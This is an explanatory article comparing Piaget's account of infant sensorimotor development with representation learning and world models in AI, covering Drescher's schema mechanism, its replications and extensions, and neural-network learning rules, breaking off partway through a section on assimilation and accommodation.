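# Piaget's theory of infant sensorimotor development and its relation to representation learning and world models in AI

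## Piaget's account of infancy and the basic ideas of world-model learning

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) was a Swiss psychologist who argued that infants build their knowledge of the world by acting on it. He thought newborns start with a few reflexes, such as sucking and grasping, and do not yet understand that things exist apart from what they see and do. Over about two years they extend and combine these reflexes until they can search for hidden things, get around obstacles and picture what is absent. Piaget called these two years the sensorimotor period, because intelligence at that age consists of sensing and moving, without language. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when they build programs and robots that begin with little knowledge and must learn, from cameras and motors, what the world contains and what their own movements will change in it. Some of these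 researchers took ideas directly from Piaget, while others arrived at designs that merely resemble his ideas.

### The question and the evidence

Piaget trained as a zoologist, and in 1919 he went to Paris to standardise an intelligence test at the Alfred Binet laboratory school. The children's wrong answers interested him more than their right ones, because children of the same age kept making the same mistakes. He came to call his life's project genetic epistemology, the study of how knowledge comes into being ("genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes). In *Genetic Epistemology*, Piaget (1968) said its central question was how the mind moves from a poorer state of knowledge to a better one. He left logicians and scientists to judge which state is better, and gave psychology the task of explaining how the mind gets from one to the other. The best evidence would have been the thinking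 of prehistoric humans. Nobody can observe that, but "there are children all around us," so he studied how individuals develop, as biologists do.

In the same lecture, Piaget rejected the idea that knowledge is a copy of reality. He argued that we must already know the original to copy it, but if knowing is copying, we know the original only through another copy and can never check the match. He concluded that knowing an object means acting on it and finding out how it can change. This argument does not apply to models that people test by their predictions, and Piaget did not intend it to. He described knowledge as a stock of possible models that experience lets us choose among.

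Piaget's evidence about infancy came from his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent. In its notice of his 1936 book on the origins of intelligence, the University of Geneva names his wife, Valentine, as his collaborator in the observations. A second book, on how infants come to know objects, space, causality and time, drew on the same records, according to the Centre Jean Piaget's *La construction du réel chez l'enfant* (2024). Piaget sat by the crib taking notes and intervened when something puzzled him.

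One of Piaget's experiments with his son Laurent shows how careful he could be. When Laurent was two months and 24 days old, Piaget tied strings from the infant's hands to celluloid balls with a rattle inside. Laurent shook them by chance, looked, and shook them more and more. Piaget refused to conclude that Laurent was shaking the balls on purpose, since a pleased infant thrashes about, and the thrashing would shake the balls and please him again. So the next day he attached a string to only the right hand and used the left as a control. Three days into the experiment, the right arm was swinging regularly while the left hardly moved, and Laurent blinked before the rattle sounded. Later Piaget moved the string to the left arm, and the left arm took over.

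In their textbook chapter *Infancy*, Ginsburg and Opper (2016) list the obvious weaknesses of Piaget's infant studies. He observed only three children, all his own, and parents are poor judges of their own children. No second observer checked his notes, and he used no statistics. Ginsburg and Opper also report that independent investigators have generally replicated his observations. The replications are good support for his descriptions of what infants do, but they give less support to his explanations. An infant who fails to look for a hidden toy may not understand that the toy still exists, or may understand this but be unable to organise a search.

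### Schema, assimilation, accommodation, equilibration

Piaget's unit of knowledge is the schema, a pattern of action that an infant can repeat, together with the situations to which the infant applies it. For example, newborns suck when something touches their lips, and Piaget considered this reflex an inherited schema. The schema is what all the infant's acts of sucking have in common, not a mental picture of a nipple.

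Assimilation means treating a thing or event in terms of a schema one already has. On his second day, Laurent made sucking movements between meals with nothing in his mouth. Piaget rejected touch as the explanation, because nothing had touched the infant's lips; hunger, because he sometimes sucked soon after a feed, when he was presumably not hungry; and a learned link between sucking and the pleasure of milk, because he had had very little time to learn one. Piaget concluded that infants tend to exercise whatever schemas they have, though he eliminated only these three alternatives and there may be others. Infants then extend sucking to new things, such as fingers, blankets and toys. Sucking also becomes selective. At 20 days Laurent, put to the breast five centimetres from the nipple, sucked the skin, let it go, searched, and settled to feed as soon as his lip touched the right place.

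Piaget (1976), in *Piaget's Theory*, wrote assimilation as a formula:

(T + I) → AT + E

T is the existing structure, I is what comes in, E is what the structure leaves out, and A is a coefficient greater than 1 that represents how use strengthens the structure. When an infant sucks the corner of a blanket, T is the sucking schema, I is the blanket, AT is the schema strengthened by sucking the blanket, and E is everything about the blanket that doesn't affect sucking, such as its colour. The formula is notation more than mathematics, since Piaget gave no way to measure its terms, but it does express his view that what infants take from an event depends on the schemas they bring to it.

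Accommodation is the change a schema undergoes because an object does not quite fit it. Piaget's example is sucking the thumb, which requires different mouth movements from sucking the breast. The infant must also get the thumb to the mouth, and Ginsburg and Opper quote Piaget's notes on this at length. Soon after Laurent turned one month old, he followed his hand with his mouth but lost it. Two days later he had begun to move his hand to his mouth, and Piaget counted thirteen returns in a row. Piaget then took the hand away and laid it near Laurent's waist, and after several failures Laurent got it back to his mouth.

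Piaget held that assimilation and accommodation always occur together. An infant who sucks a thumb treats it as something to suck and adjusts the mouth to it in the same movement. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1955) called the two processes poles of one interaction and added that they oppose each other, because assimilation is conservative and resists each new adjustment. Textbooks often present them as alternatives. In Baylor University's *Piaget's Sensorimotor and Preoperational Stages*, a child assimilates by calling every four-legged animal "doggie" and, once that no longer works, accommodates "instead" by forming a new concept. A computer program with one part that assimilates and another that accommodates would therefore match the textbook version of the theory rather than Piaget's own.

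Equilibration is Piaget's name for the process that balances assimilation and accommodation and drives development. For example, when the thumb slips out and sucking stops, the infant makes adjustments that restore sucking in a more capable form. Piaget wrote that pretend play, in which a child might treat a pebble as bread, results when assimilation dominates, and that imitation results when accommodation dominates. Equilibration is the vaguest of his four terms because it describes an outcome more clearly than a procedure for reaching it. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023), a review of programs in Piaget's tradition, treats it as part of assimilation and accommodation.

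The word "schema" has several meanings. In French, Piaget used *schème* for patterns of action and *schéma* for simplified images, such as the map of a town. Margaret Cook's 1955 translation calls the action patterns "schemata". A note in the 1976 chapter reserves "scheme" for the action patterns and "schema" for the images, but an infant's "sucking schema" appears a few pages later. Writers on AI mostly use "schema" for the pattern of action. Two other uses have little to do with Piaget's. In 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett used "schema" for the organised past experience through which people reconstruct, and often distort, what they remember. In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues used it for a pattern of activity that the units of a neural network tend to settle into together, and that is not stored as a separate entry anywhere in the network.

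### The six substages

Piaget divided the sensorimotor period into six substages. Three are named after the circular reaction, his term for repeating an action because of the result it produced. The ages below are the usual textbook ones, and the examples of behaviour come from his notes on Laurent and Lucienne.

| Substage | Usual age | Typical behaviour | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reflexes | Birth to 1 month | Laurent sucks between meals and learns to find the nipple | Reflexes improve with use |
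| 2. Primary circular reactions | 1–4 months | Laurent brings his thumb to his mouth again and again | The infant repeats an action for its effect on his or her own body |
| 3. Secondary circular reactions | 4–8 months | Laurent swings one arm to shake a rattle on a string | The effect lies outside the body |
| 4. Coordination of secondary schemas | 8–12 months | Laurent knocks his father's hand aside to reach a matchbox | The goal comes first, and one schema serves as the means to another |
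| 5. Tertiary circular reactions | 12–18 months | Laurent drops a toy swan from one position after another and watches it fall | The infant varies an action to find out what will happen |
| 6. Beginning of representation | 18–24 months | Lucienne studies a slit in a matchbox, opens and shuts her own mouth, then pulls the slit wider to get a chain out | The infant works out a solution before acting and can call absent things to mind |

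These ages are approximate. Ginsburg and Opper extend the third substage to ten months and fit the fourth into the next two. Piaget's own children often ran ahead of the timetable. Laurent mastered the rattle before he was three months old and varied the fall of his toys at ten months, and Lucienne solved the matchbox problem at sixteen months. Piaget expected such differences. He noted that Jacqueline, born in winter and bundled up against the cold, had less chance than the others to practise coordinating hand and eye. But he insisted that the order of the substages was fixed, because all three children had followed it and because each substage supplies the material for the next.

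Piaget thought that infants construct their understanding of objects, space, causality and time together, across the six substages. At first they experience only shifting images that seem to depend on their own activity. By the end they experience a world of objects that persist when out of sight. Later experiments have led many psychologists to think that this sense of object permanence begins much earlier than Piaget believed. In this world, objects and the infant's own body share a single space, objects act on one another without the infant's help, and events follow an order that does not depend on what the infant was doing. Knowledge of the self also develops during this period, as infants discover that they are each "a cause among other causes".

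### Networks, losses and learned features

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Stacked layers of these units can approximate very complicated relations between input and output.

To train a network, an engineer first chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A procedure called gradient descent then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a weight *w* and a loss *L* the rule is

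w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. Training repeats this step a very large number of times on different examples.

In a simple example, a camera is mounted above a table that holds a robot arm and a cup. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes a list of 12,288 numbers. An encoder is a network that turns this list into a much shorter one, of perhaps 32 numbers. The short list is the image's learned representation, and engineers call its numbers features. Nobody decides beforehand what each feature will stand for. After training, one feature may track the cup's position, or a dozen may encode it together.

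The features a network learns depend on its training task. For years the usual task was to reproduce labels that people had attached to images, such as "cup" or "dog". Self-supervised learning instead trains a network to predict one part of its data from another, such as the next camera image from the current one. People don't have to supply the right answer, because it is already in the data.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. Write *o(t)* for what the camera records at time *t* and *a(t)* for the command sent to the arm. The basic scheme has two steps:

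z(t) = enc(o(t))

ẑ(t+1) = pred(z(t), a(t))

The encoder turns the observation into a latent state *z(t)*, and a second network, the predictor, computes the next latent state from this one and the action. The hat marks a prediction. A program can feed each prediction back into the predictor with another possible action, which lets it predict several steps ahead without moving the arm, compare the outcomes and choose among them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a further advantage over plain reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such a program has to start again when the reward changes, whereas a model of how cups slide remains useful whether the task is to fetch the cup or to avoid it.

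Two equations are not enough for most real situations. If the cup slides behind a box, no encoder can recover it from the current image alone. The models that Oh describes therefore keep a running summary *h(t)*, which they update from the previous summary, the previous latent state and the previous action. The encoder uses this summary and the new image, while the predictor uses only the summary. Many such models also draw their predictions at random from a range of possibilities, so they can produce several futures when several are likely. Oh adds that people now also use "world model" more loosely, for predictive regularities inside a large network that has no separate predictor to run forward.

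### Predicting pixels and predicting features

A world model needs a loss, and the choice of loss decides much of what the model learns. One option is to predict the next image itself. A third network, the decoder, turns the predicted latent state back into pixels, and the loss is the squared difference from what the camera records:

L = ‖dec(ẑ(t+1)) − o(t+1)‖²

The strength of this method is that the camera sets the target, so the network cannot change it. But every pixel counts equally, so the unimportant flicker of leaves outside a window may add more to the loss than a small cup does.

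Uncertainty is also a problem. Suppose the cup may tip either way, so a given pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1). A prediction *p* then has an expected squared error of ½p² + ½(1 − p)², which is smallest at p = ½. The best single prediction is therefore grey, and the predicted image shows two faint cups instead of one solid cup. This problem is less severe in models that sample their predictions.

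The other option is to leave the pixels alone and predict the features of the next image:

L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − enc(o(t+1))‖²

The encoder can now discard the leaves and keep the cup. But the target has become an output of the network being trained, so the model can reach zero loss without learning anything. If the encoder produces the same 32 numbers, say all zeros, for every image, and the predictor always produces zeros too, the prediction always matches the target. Engineers call this collapse. To guard against it, some also train the model to reconstruct the image, and some add a penalty when the features do not vary from one image to the next. Others compute the target with a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder that the loss does not adjust directly. The constant answer is still possible in principle with this last method, but in practice training usually avoids it.

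Feature prediction resembles Piaget's formula, in which a structure takes in part of an event and leaves out the remainder, E. However, an infant's sucking schema ignores whatever makes no difference to sucking, while an encoder trained by feature prediction ignores whatever does not help lower the loss. If the training data are recordings in which nobody chose an action, action plays no part in what the encoder ignores.

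### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, a representation is the set of features that a network computes from its input. The features need not stand for anything absent. The 32 numbers that an encoder computes for a cup in view are a representation. The 32 zeros that a collapsed encoder outputs for every input are also a representation, but a useless one.

Piaget used "representation" in a much more demanding sense, to mean calling a thing to mind when it is absent, through an image, a symbol or a word. He dated this ability to the end of the sensorimotor period. Ginsburg and Opper describe Jacqueline, who at sixteen months watched in amazement as a visiting boy screamed and stamped in his playpen. The next day she screamed in her own playpen, tried to move it and stamped her foot. The boy had gone, so she must have recalled something of the scene.

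Much of the comparison depends on which sense of "representation" a writer has in mind. At 20 days, Laurent could tell the nipple from the skin around it. That already requires a representation by the engineer's standard, but by Piaget's he was well over a year away from having one. The statement that infants and networks both "learn representations" is therefore true but nearly trivial in the engineer's sense, and a strong claim about machines in Piaget's. World models with a memory fall in between. A latent state that still encodes the position of a cup behind a box holds information about something absent, but whether this amounts to calling the cup to mind is disputed.

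### Influence and resemblance

Piaget clearly influenced one line of AI research. Johnston traces it through Gary Drescher, whose program of around 1990 learned its own schemas, to developmental robotics, which models robots' learning on children's. By Johnston's account, researchers have implemented "schemas" as rules, software objects, finite state machines and neural networks, and have adopted Piaget's other ideas to varying degrees. Johnston also quotes Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Johnston presents the proposal as an anticipation of this work, which isn't evidence that Piaget influenced Turing.

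The second claim is that AI systems develop as Piaget said infants do. Establishing this requires evidence about what the systems start with, what makes them change, and the order in which their abilities appear, rather than citations of Piaget. A world model might develop this way in some respects even if its designers never read Piaget, and a program based on his books might not. Oh traces world models to reinforcement learning, where engineers were already using learned models of an environment to plan.

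## The schema as a prediction of what an action will do

Turing proposed in 1950 to simulate a child's mind and then educate it, but little work followed until the 1980s, when Gary Drescher, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began turning Piaget's theory of infancy into a program. Drescher argued in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* (1980) that Piaget had described what assimilation and accommodation do, but not how they do it. He proposed to treat Piaget's account as a specification and build a mechanism that met it. He assumed only that the theory was plausible, not that it was right, and he expected it to help with debugging. Human infants make mistakes that look bizarre to adults, so a programmer would need to know which mistakes to expect in order to tell whether an artificial infant was making progress.

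The program took most of a decade to complete. *Genetic AI* (Drescher, 1986) still called the mechanism "not yet implemented", and *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (Drescher, 1987) reported results from a partial version. The full program appeared in Drescher's doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), which MIT Press published as a book in 1991. Drescher's supervisor was Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with Piaget in Geneva.

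Drescher kept both parts of Piaget's schema, the pattern of action and the situations to which the infant applies it, and called them the action and the context. He added a third part, the result, so a Drescher schema is a prediction that a certain action, in a certain context, will have a certain result. For example, if something is touching the left side of the hand, grasping will leave the hand holding something. A program can record how often such a prediction is right, which it could not do with a mere habit of grasping. But Drescher's version leaves out the tendency to exercise a schema, which Laurent showed when he sucked with nothing in his mouth. A Drescher schema only describes what would happen if the program took the action, and a separate part of the program chooses what to do.

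### The simulated infant

Drescher's infant lives in a simulated world, which Ramstad (1993) describes in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* after rebuilding the program from Drescher's published descriptions. The world is a grid of 7 by 7 squares, seen from above. The infant's body fills one square and never moves. Its only hand can reach a block of 3 by 3 squares in front of the body, and its gaze takes in a window of 5 by 5 squares that can shift to nine positions. Two other objects each move about once every 200 time steps around a circuit of four squares, and only one of them ever comes within reach. The infant has ten actions: four move the hand by one square, four shift the gaze by one square, one closes the hand and one opens it.

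The infant senses this world through 141 items, each of which is either on or off.

| What the items report | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Position of the hand | 9 |
| Direction of the gaze | 9 |
| Whether anything is at each place in the visual field | 25 |
| Visual details at the five central places, 16 for each | 80 |
| Touch on the four sides of the hand and of the body | 8 |
| Texture at the fingers and taste at the mouth | 8 |
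| Whether the hand is closed, and whether it is holding something | 2 |

These descriptions are for human readers. The program receives only 141 unlabelled values, which the thesis chapter *Goal-independent Learning* calls a "bag of bits", and it has to find out which of them its actions affect. Unlike Piaget's newborn, it has no reflexes that already connect a touch on the lips with sucking. But it has a large advantage over the newborn, because its sensors make no errors and some of them already detect useful facts, such as whether the hand is holding something.

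### How "grasp" acquires a result and a context

The program starts with ten bare schemas, one for each action. A bare schema has an empty context and an empty result, so it predicts nothing. Ramstad writes the one for grasping as /grasp/, with the context on the left and the result on the right. There are far too many possible contexts for the program to fill in a schema by testing each one. A context can require an item to be on, require it to be off or ignore it, so 141 items allow 3¹⁴¹ contexts, or about 2 × 10⁶⁷.

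Drescher's solution, which he called marginal attribution, is to find a result first and look for the context afterwards, one item at a time. The program compares how often each item turns on after an action with how often it turns on after other actions. In 2004, Holmes and Isbell, in *Schema Learning*, wrote this test as a ratio:

P(item on at t+1 | action at t) / P(item on at t+1 | some other action at t) > θ₁

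where θ₁ is a threshold greater than 1. Drescher's program counts only the occasions on which the item was off beforehand, and it runs a matching test for items that turn off.

Suppose, for example, that the program has taken 10,000 actions, and 1,000 of them were grasps. The item "holding" turned on after 80 of the grasps. It also turned on after 10 of the other 9,000 actions, because of a slightly faulty sensor. The two rates are 0.08 and about 0.0011, and their ratio is 72, so the program creates a new Drescher schema, /grasp/holding. The schema's prediction is right after only 8% of grasps, but the program can now look for the conditions under which a grasp succeeds.

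The measure of success is reliability, the probability that the result follows when the context holds and the program takes the action:

Rel(C/a/R) = P(R at t+1 | C and a at t)

An item earns a place in the context if it raises the reliability by a large enough factor:

Rel(C and item/a/R) / Rel(C/a/R) > θ₂

In the same invented counts, suppose something was touching the left side of the hand before 100 of the 1,000 grasps. Of those 100 grasps, 80 succeeded, and none of the other 900 did. Adding "touch on the left" to the context raises the reliability tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.8, so the program creates the schema touch on the left/grasp/holding. The hand might already have been closed in the 20 of these grasps that failed. If so, the program can add "hand not closed" to the context by the same test.

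Drescher's program approximates these ratios with a small counter for each pairing of a schema with an item. The program alternates between trials with the item on and trials with it off. Evidence that fits the trend moves the counter two points away from zero, and contrary evidence moves it three points back. The program creates a new schema when the counter reaches 15 in either direction. Because the steps are uneven, a short run of coincidences rarely moves the counter that far. When several items qualify at once, the program picks the one that is on least often, which it treats as the most specific. It never deletes the parent schema, but it stops collecting statistics for the parent on cases that the more specific child already covers.

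Drescher's 1980 paper contrasted his approach with associationism, the theory that the mind simply links events that occur together, which he thought reduced learning to "passive tabulation". Marginal attribution also involves a great deal of tabulation, but each new schema changes what the program tabulates next. The program cannot look for the conditions that make /grasp/holding succeed until it has created that schema.

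The method can miss items that predict an outcome only in combination, because each item must help by itself. Suppose a drawer opens only when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. The drawer opens on half of all attempts, and also on half of the attempts made with the first switch on. The same is true of the second switch. Neither switch raises the reliability, so the method adds neither to the context, although the two together would predict the outcome perfectly.

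### Synthetic items and hidden state

Sometimes no item will make a schema reliable, because the result depends on something out of sight. Suppose the program has a schema which predicts that shifting the gaze to a certain position will reveal a particular visual detail. The detail belongs to an object that moves among four squares, spending about equal time in each, so the prediction comes true only about a quarter of the time. But the object stays in each square for about 200 steps, so if it was there a moment ago, it is very probably still there. With a 1 in 200 chance of moving at each step, the probability is still about 95% ten steps later.

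Drescher's program detects such cases with a second statistic, local consistency, which is the probability that a schema succeeds given that it succeeded the last time. When a schema has low reliability but high local consistency, the program creates a synthetic item. This item is on when the schema, known as its host, would succeed if the program activated it.

The program has to infer the value of a synthetic item because no sensor measures it. The program turns the item on when its host schema has just succeeded and off when that schema has just failed. Other reliable schemas can also predict the item's value. Without new evidence, the item keeps its value for the average time that value has lasted in the past, and then becomes "unknown".

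A synthetic item can therefore stay on after the infant looks away, recording that something is present where the infant is not looking. This is why Drescher saw synthetic items as the start of object permanence, the understanding that objects persist unseen. In the 1987 paper, Drescher emphasised that synthetic items stand for states that no logical combination of the existing items could express, and sketched how they might lead an infant to this understanding. The idea is faithful to Piaget's view that knowing an object means acting on it, because in Drescher's program "there is something over there" means only "looking over there would reveal it".

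However, a synthetic item represents much less than an object. The item in the example concerns one detail at one place. When the object moves to the next square, that item should turn off and an item for the new square should turn on, but neither item indicates that the same object is involved. According to Ramstad, Drescher's program went somewhat further. It built items that tied a particular texture to a particular hand position, in effect recording where one recognisable object is. It also learned that looking at a place where something can be touched will reveal it, and that reaching to a place where something is visible will touch it.

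In the terms of current world models, synthetic items are part of the latent state. Drescher's program computes each one from its previous value, the sensors and the action just taken, much as a world model with a memory updates its running summary *h(t)*. In a neural network, an engineer usually fixes the number of hidden variables in advance, and gradient descent determines what they encode, often spreading one fact over many of them. Drescher's program instead adds hidden variables one at a time, when its predictions fail in a particular way, and a person can read the definition of each.

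### What the program learned, and what Ramstad could confirm

Drescher ran the program on a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, using more than 4,000 processors for about a day, until the memory was full. The run in the thesis stopped at roughly 3,600 schemas and the run in the book at roughly 7,400. By Ramstad's account, the program learned how to grasp, how to move the hand and the gaze from one position to the next, and how to centre an object in its view. It then chained schemas into composite actions, each of which can reach a given result from various starting points. It used these actions to learn to touch what it saw and to look at what it touched.

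Ramstad writes that the order of these achievements closely matches the order Piaget described. Drescher had planned from the beginning to use Piaget's sequence as a "roadmap" for revising the mechanism, which weakens this match as evidence for Piaget. Part of the order also follows from the design, since a program cannot chain reliable schemas together before it has any.

Drescher's two accounts each rested on a single run, and undocumented details of the code might have produced the results. Ramstad therefore rewrote the program for an ordinary workstation and ran it 20 times with different random numbers, with each run taking roughly two days. In all 20 runs, the program learned that grasping closes the hand. In 19, it learned that grasping can leave the hand holding something, and in 18 of those it added touch on the left to the context. Eighty possible schemas describe how an object's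 image moves across the visual field when the gaze shifts. The program found 55 of them in Drescher's run and an average of about 41 in Ramstad's.

Nine of the runs also produced a schema that surprised Ramstad. It predicts that grasping will leave the hand closed if the hand is open beforehand. The condition is correct because, in Ramstad's version of the world, a closed hand opens by itself after three time steps, and grasping again does not keep it closed any longer.

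Ramstad divided Drescher's results into 22 categories and confirmed 11 of them. The thesis and the book define another category differently, and no run produced anything that met the thesis's stricter definition. The other ten depend on composite actions, which Ramstad had not fully implemented. They include all of Drescher's results about synthetic items and unseen objects. The replication therefore strongly supports marginal attribution but leaves the most Piagetian part of the work untested. Ramstad's program chose every action at random, so the results it reproduced require neither goals nor curiosity.

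### Replacing the assumption of persistence

Holmes and Isbell tested synthetic items on three small artificial systems whose states the sensors only partly reveal. They compared Drescher's rules with their own revised set, running each set with and without synthetic items. They measured error as the share of wrong predictions about the next sensor reading, averaged over ten runs of 10,000 steps.

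| Learner | Flip | Float/reset | Modified float/reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher's rules, no synthetic items | 39.9% | 13.9% | 31.5% |
| Drescher's rules, with synthetic items | 42.6% | 14.0% | 29.9% |
| Revised rules, no synthetic items | 33.1% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| Revised rules, with synthetic items | 2.0% | 13.6% | 0.7% |

Drescher's synthetic items barely helped, and they made predictions worse on the flip system. Holmes and Isbell trace the problem to the rule that a synthetic item keeps its value for its average duration. That rule suits an object that stays in one place for 200 steps. The hidden state in the flip system lasts a much shorter time, so the item keeps its value after the state has ended.

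The revised rules drop the requirement of local consistency. The program creates a synthetic item whenever a schema remains unreliable and no further context would help, and it sets the item's value from the predictions of other schemas instead of from average durations. With these changes, the error on flip and modified float/reset falls to zero after a period of learning, though the averages in the table include that period. In the original float/reset system, the outcome is partly random, and no learner got its error much below 14%.

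Holmes and Isbell note that Drescher required local consistency to capture the kind of persistence that Piaget studied. To that extent, Drescher built in the expectation that hidden things last, so the program did not learn it. Under the revised rules, experience determines how long a hidden state lasts and what changes it. This is closer to Piaget's view that infants construct object permanence instead of starting with it.

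Holmes and Isbell also tried their program on recordings of nine Japanese speakers pronouncing a pair of vowels. They represented each moment of sound with 12 sensors, each with five possible values, and switched synthetic items off. After learning had stopped, the program mispredicted 1.6% of readings, compared with 30.3% for a rule that always predicts no change. To make the problem manageable, they had to delete poor schemas and limit each context to three items. When they lowered the limit to two items, the error after learning was 9.0%.

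They then compared their program with predictive state representations, a method that other researchers had recently introduced. That method describes the hidden state of a system entirely through predictions about possible experiments. An experiment, called a test, is a series of actions and observations:

q = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ

The state at any moment is a list of probabilities, one for each of a fixed set of core tests. Each is the probability that the test's observations would occur if the learner carried out the test's actions. A synthetic item is similar but simpler, a single on/off prediction about what would follow one action. Neither method needs to describe the hidden state directly, and both can summarise a long history without storing it.

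The two methods were almost equally accurate. Neither made any errors on flip. On the three other systems, the predictive state representations had errors of 11.5%, 4.7% and 20.2%, and the schema learner had 13.4%, 6.5% and 21.1%. The schema learner needed at most 30,000 steps of experience, while the predictive state representations had needed between one and ten million, as well as access to the true structure of the system. Holmes and Isbell could include only systems in which single-step tests were enough to predict the next observation, so the comparison does not cover the longer predictions for which multi-step tests exist.

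### One schema for many objects

The 80 schemas for shifting the gaze all express the same fact, that things appear to move the opposite way when the gaze moves. Drescher's design is wasteful here, because the program cannot represent a general rule about squares and so has to learn this fact separately for every square and every direction.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, addressed this problem at the company Vicarious. They credit Drescher with the term "schema" and with inspiring the early development of their model. Their program describes a scene as a list of entities, such as balls, bricks and walls, each with attributes such as a position and a type. A schema in their program is a template that applies to any entities that fit it. If the program learns what happens when a ball meets one piece of wall, it can apply the same schema to every other piece. Each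 schema is active only when all its conditions hold, and an attribute turns on if at least one active schema predicts it. For schemas with probabilities p₁ to pₖ of being active, the combined prediction is

P(attribute on) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Keeping the possible causes separate lets the program reason backwards from a result it wants to an action that would bring it about.

Kansky and colleagues tested the program on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They trained it on a small version of the game and then changed the layout without further training. They compared it with A3C, a neural network that learns which actions earn points without learning a model of the game. Some copies of A3C received only the image, and others also received information about the entities.

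| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall across the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The scores are average points per game. A3C's scores come from the best two of five training runs and the Schema Network's from all five, so a few unlucky A3C runs do not explain the difference. But the experiment compares a program that has a model with one that does not. When the layout changes, the Schema Network can make a new plan using what it already learned about how balls bounce, whereas A3C can only apply the policy it learned on the old layout. Kansky and colleagues did not test a neural network that had learned a world model from the same entities, which would have been a closer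 comparison.

The Schema Network also has to be given the entities and their types. Kansky and colleagues supplied these in their experiments and assume that in general a separate vision system would do so. The games had no randomness, and the program always received the exact position of every entity. Its learning procedure also requires that the same situation never lead to two different outcomes in the data, so the researchers removed such contradictions beforehand. Drescher's program was slower and more limited, but it could learn from outcomes that varied.

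### Where the method breaks down

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of computation. At each time step, Drescher's program compares every item with every schema, so the work is proportional to the number of items times the number of schemas. *Goal-independent Learning* reports more than 7,000 schemas after 10,000 to 20,000 steps in the grid world, and the eventual total is apparently at least in the tens of thousands. With 141 items, 7,000 schemas require about a million comparisons per step. The small camera image described earlier consists of 12,288 numbers. Even if each were a single on/off item, the same 7,000 schemas would require 86 million comparisons per step.

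*Goal-independent Learning* describes one remedy, a version of the program that updates its statistics only for items that have changed in the last two steps, and mainly for the schemas that make predictions about them. The amount of computation then depends on how much is happening in the world rather than on how much the infant can sense. This version cannot connect an action with an effect that appears many steps later, but that did little harm in the grid world, where effects are immediate.

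Faster computers have made the arithmetic much less of an obstacle than it was in 1989, and neural networks now perform far more than 86 million operations per step. The harder problem is finding meaningful items. "Touch on the left" is a useful condition for grasping because a programmer chose an item that identifies the right situations. A single pixel identifies almost nothing, because the same cup produces different pixels when it moves slightly or the light changes. No one pixel makes a grasp noticeably more reliable, and marginal attribution needs each item to help by itself, so it could not find useful conditions among pixels. *Goal-independent Learning* shows how to turn a continuous measurement into items by dividing its range into intervals, but this only produces more items of the same kind.

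Drescher's synthetic items do not solve this problem, because they add hidden conditions to a set of items that is already meaningful and cannot turn raw pixels into such a set. The limitation persists in recent work. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) still describes the triple of context, action and result as a central concept of AI in Piaget's tradition, but as easy to implement only in symbolic systems, which work with ready-made units such as Drescher's items.

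Current neural networks supply the missing step by using an encoder that learns features from pixels. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so a pixel that predicts nothing by itself can still contribute to a highly predictive feature. A network with one hidden layer can represent the drawer with two switches, which marginal attribution cannot learn. Many image networks also apply the same weights at every position in the image, so they do not have to learn 80 versions of the same fact about the gaze.

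But they lack the clarity of Drescher's design. Anyone can read the schema touch on the left/grasp/holding, look up its reliability and see which earlier schema it came from. Ramstad considered this a major advantage over neural networks, whose rules are difficult to extract from their weights. Drescher's program can also add a fact about grasping without changing what it has learned about looking. In a neural network the two may share weights, so training on one can worsen what the network has learned about the other.

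## Assimilation and accommodation as rules for learning

Piaget held that assimilation and accommodation are inseparable, since only a schema already in use can be adjusted. But he also held that assimilation "always resists new accommodations". A learning rule that followed his account would therefore link the two processes closely and limit how much a schema changes when something does not fit it.

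Piaget thought accommodation itself develops. At first it only adjusts a schema to the details of whatever the infant is sucking or grasping. Later, schemas split into more specialised ones, and infants begin to pursue novelty for its own sake.

Three mechanisms in artificial learners might correspond to assimilation and accommodation, and researchers have disagreed about which is which. In the first, a network processes an input with its weights fixed. In the second, it changes its weights. In the third, a program changes its own structure, by adding units to a network or splitting one state into two.

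### Fixed weights and changing weights

The psychologist James McClelland made the simplest proposal in 1989. According to *Developmental Transitions*, a book chapter by Thomas Shultz, McClelland compared assimilation to a neural network processing an input without changing its weights, and accommodation to changing them.

A network with a single output unit is enough to test this comparison. The unit multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get an output y. If the correct output is t and the loss is ½(t − y)², gradient descent gives this rule:

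wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

The rule uses the network's output y, so the network has to process an input before it can learn from it. The rule also multiplies the error by xᵢ, so a weight changes only when its input is active. Accommodation therefore depends on assimilation, as Piaget said. The reverse is not true, because the network still processes inputs after an engineer switches learning off.

The comparison also leaves out part of what Piaget meant by assimilation. In his formula, using a schema strengthens it, but under the rule above, a correct output changes no weights.

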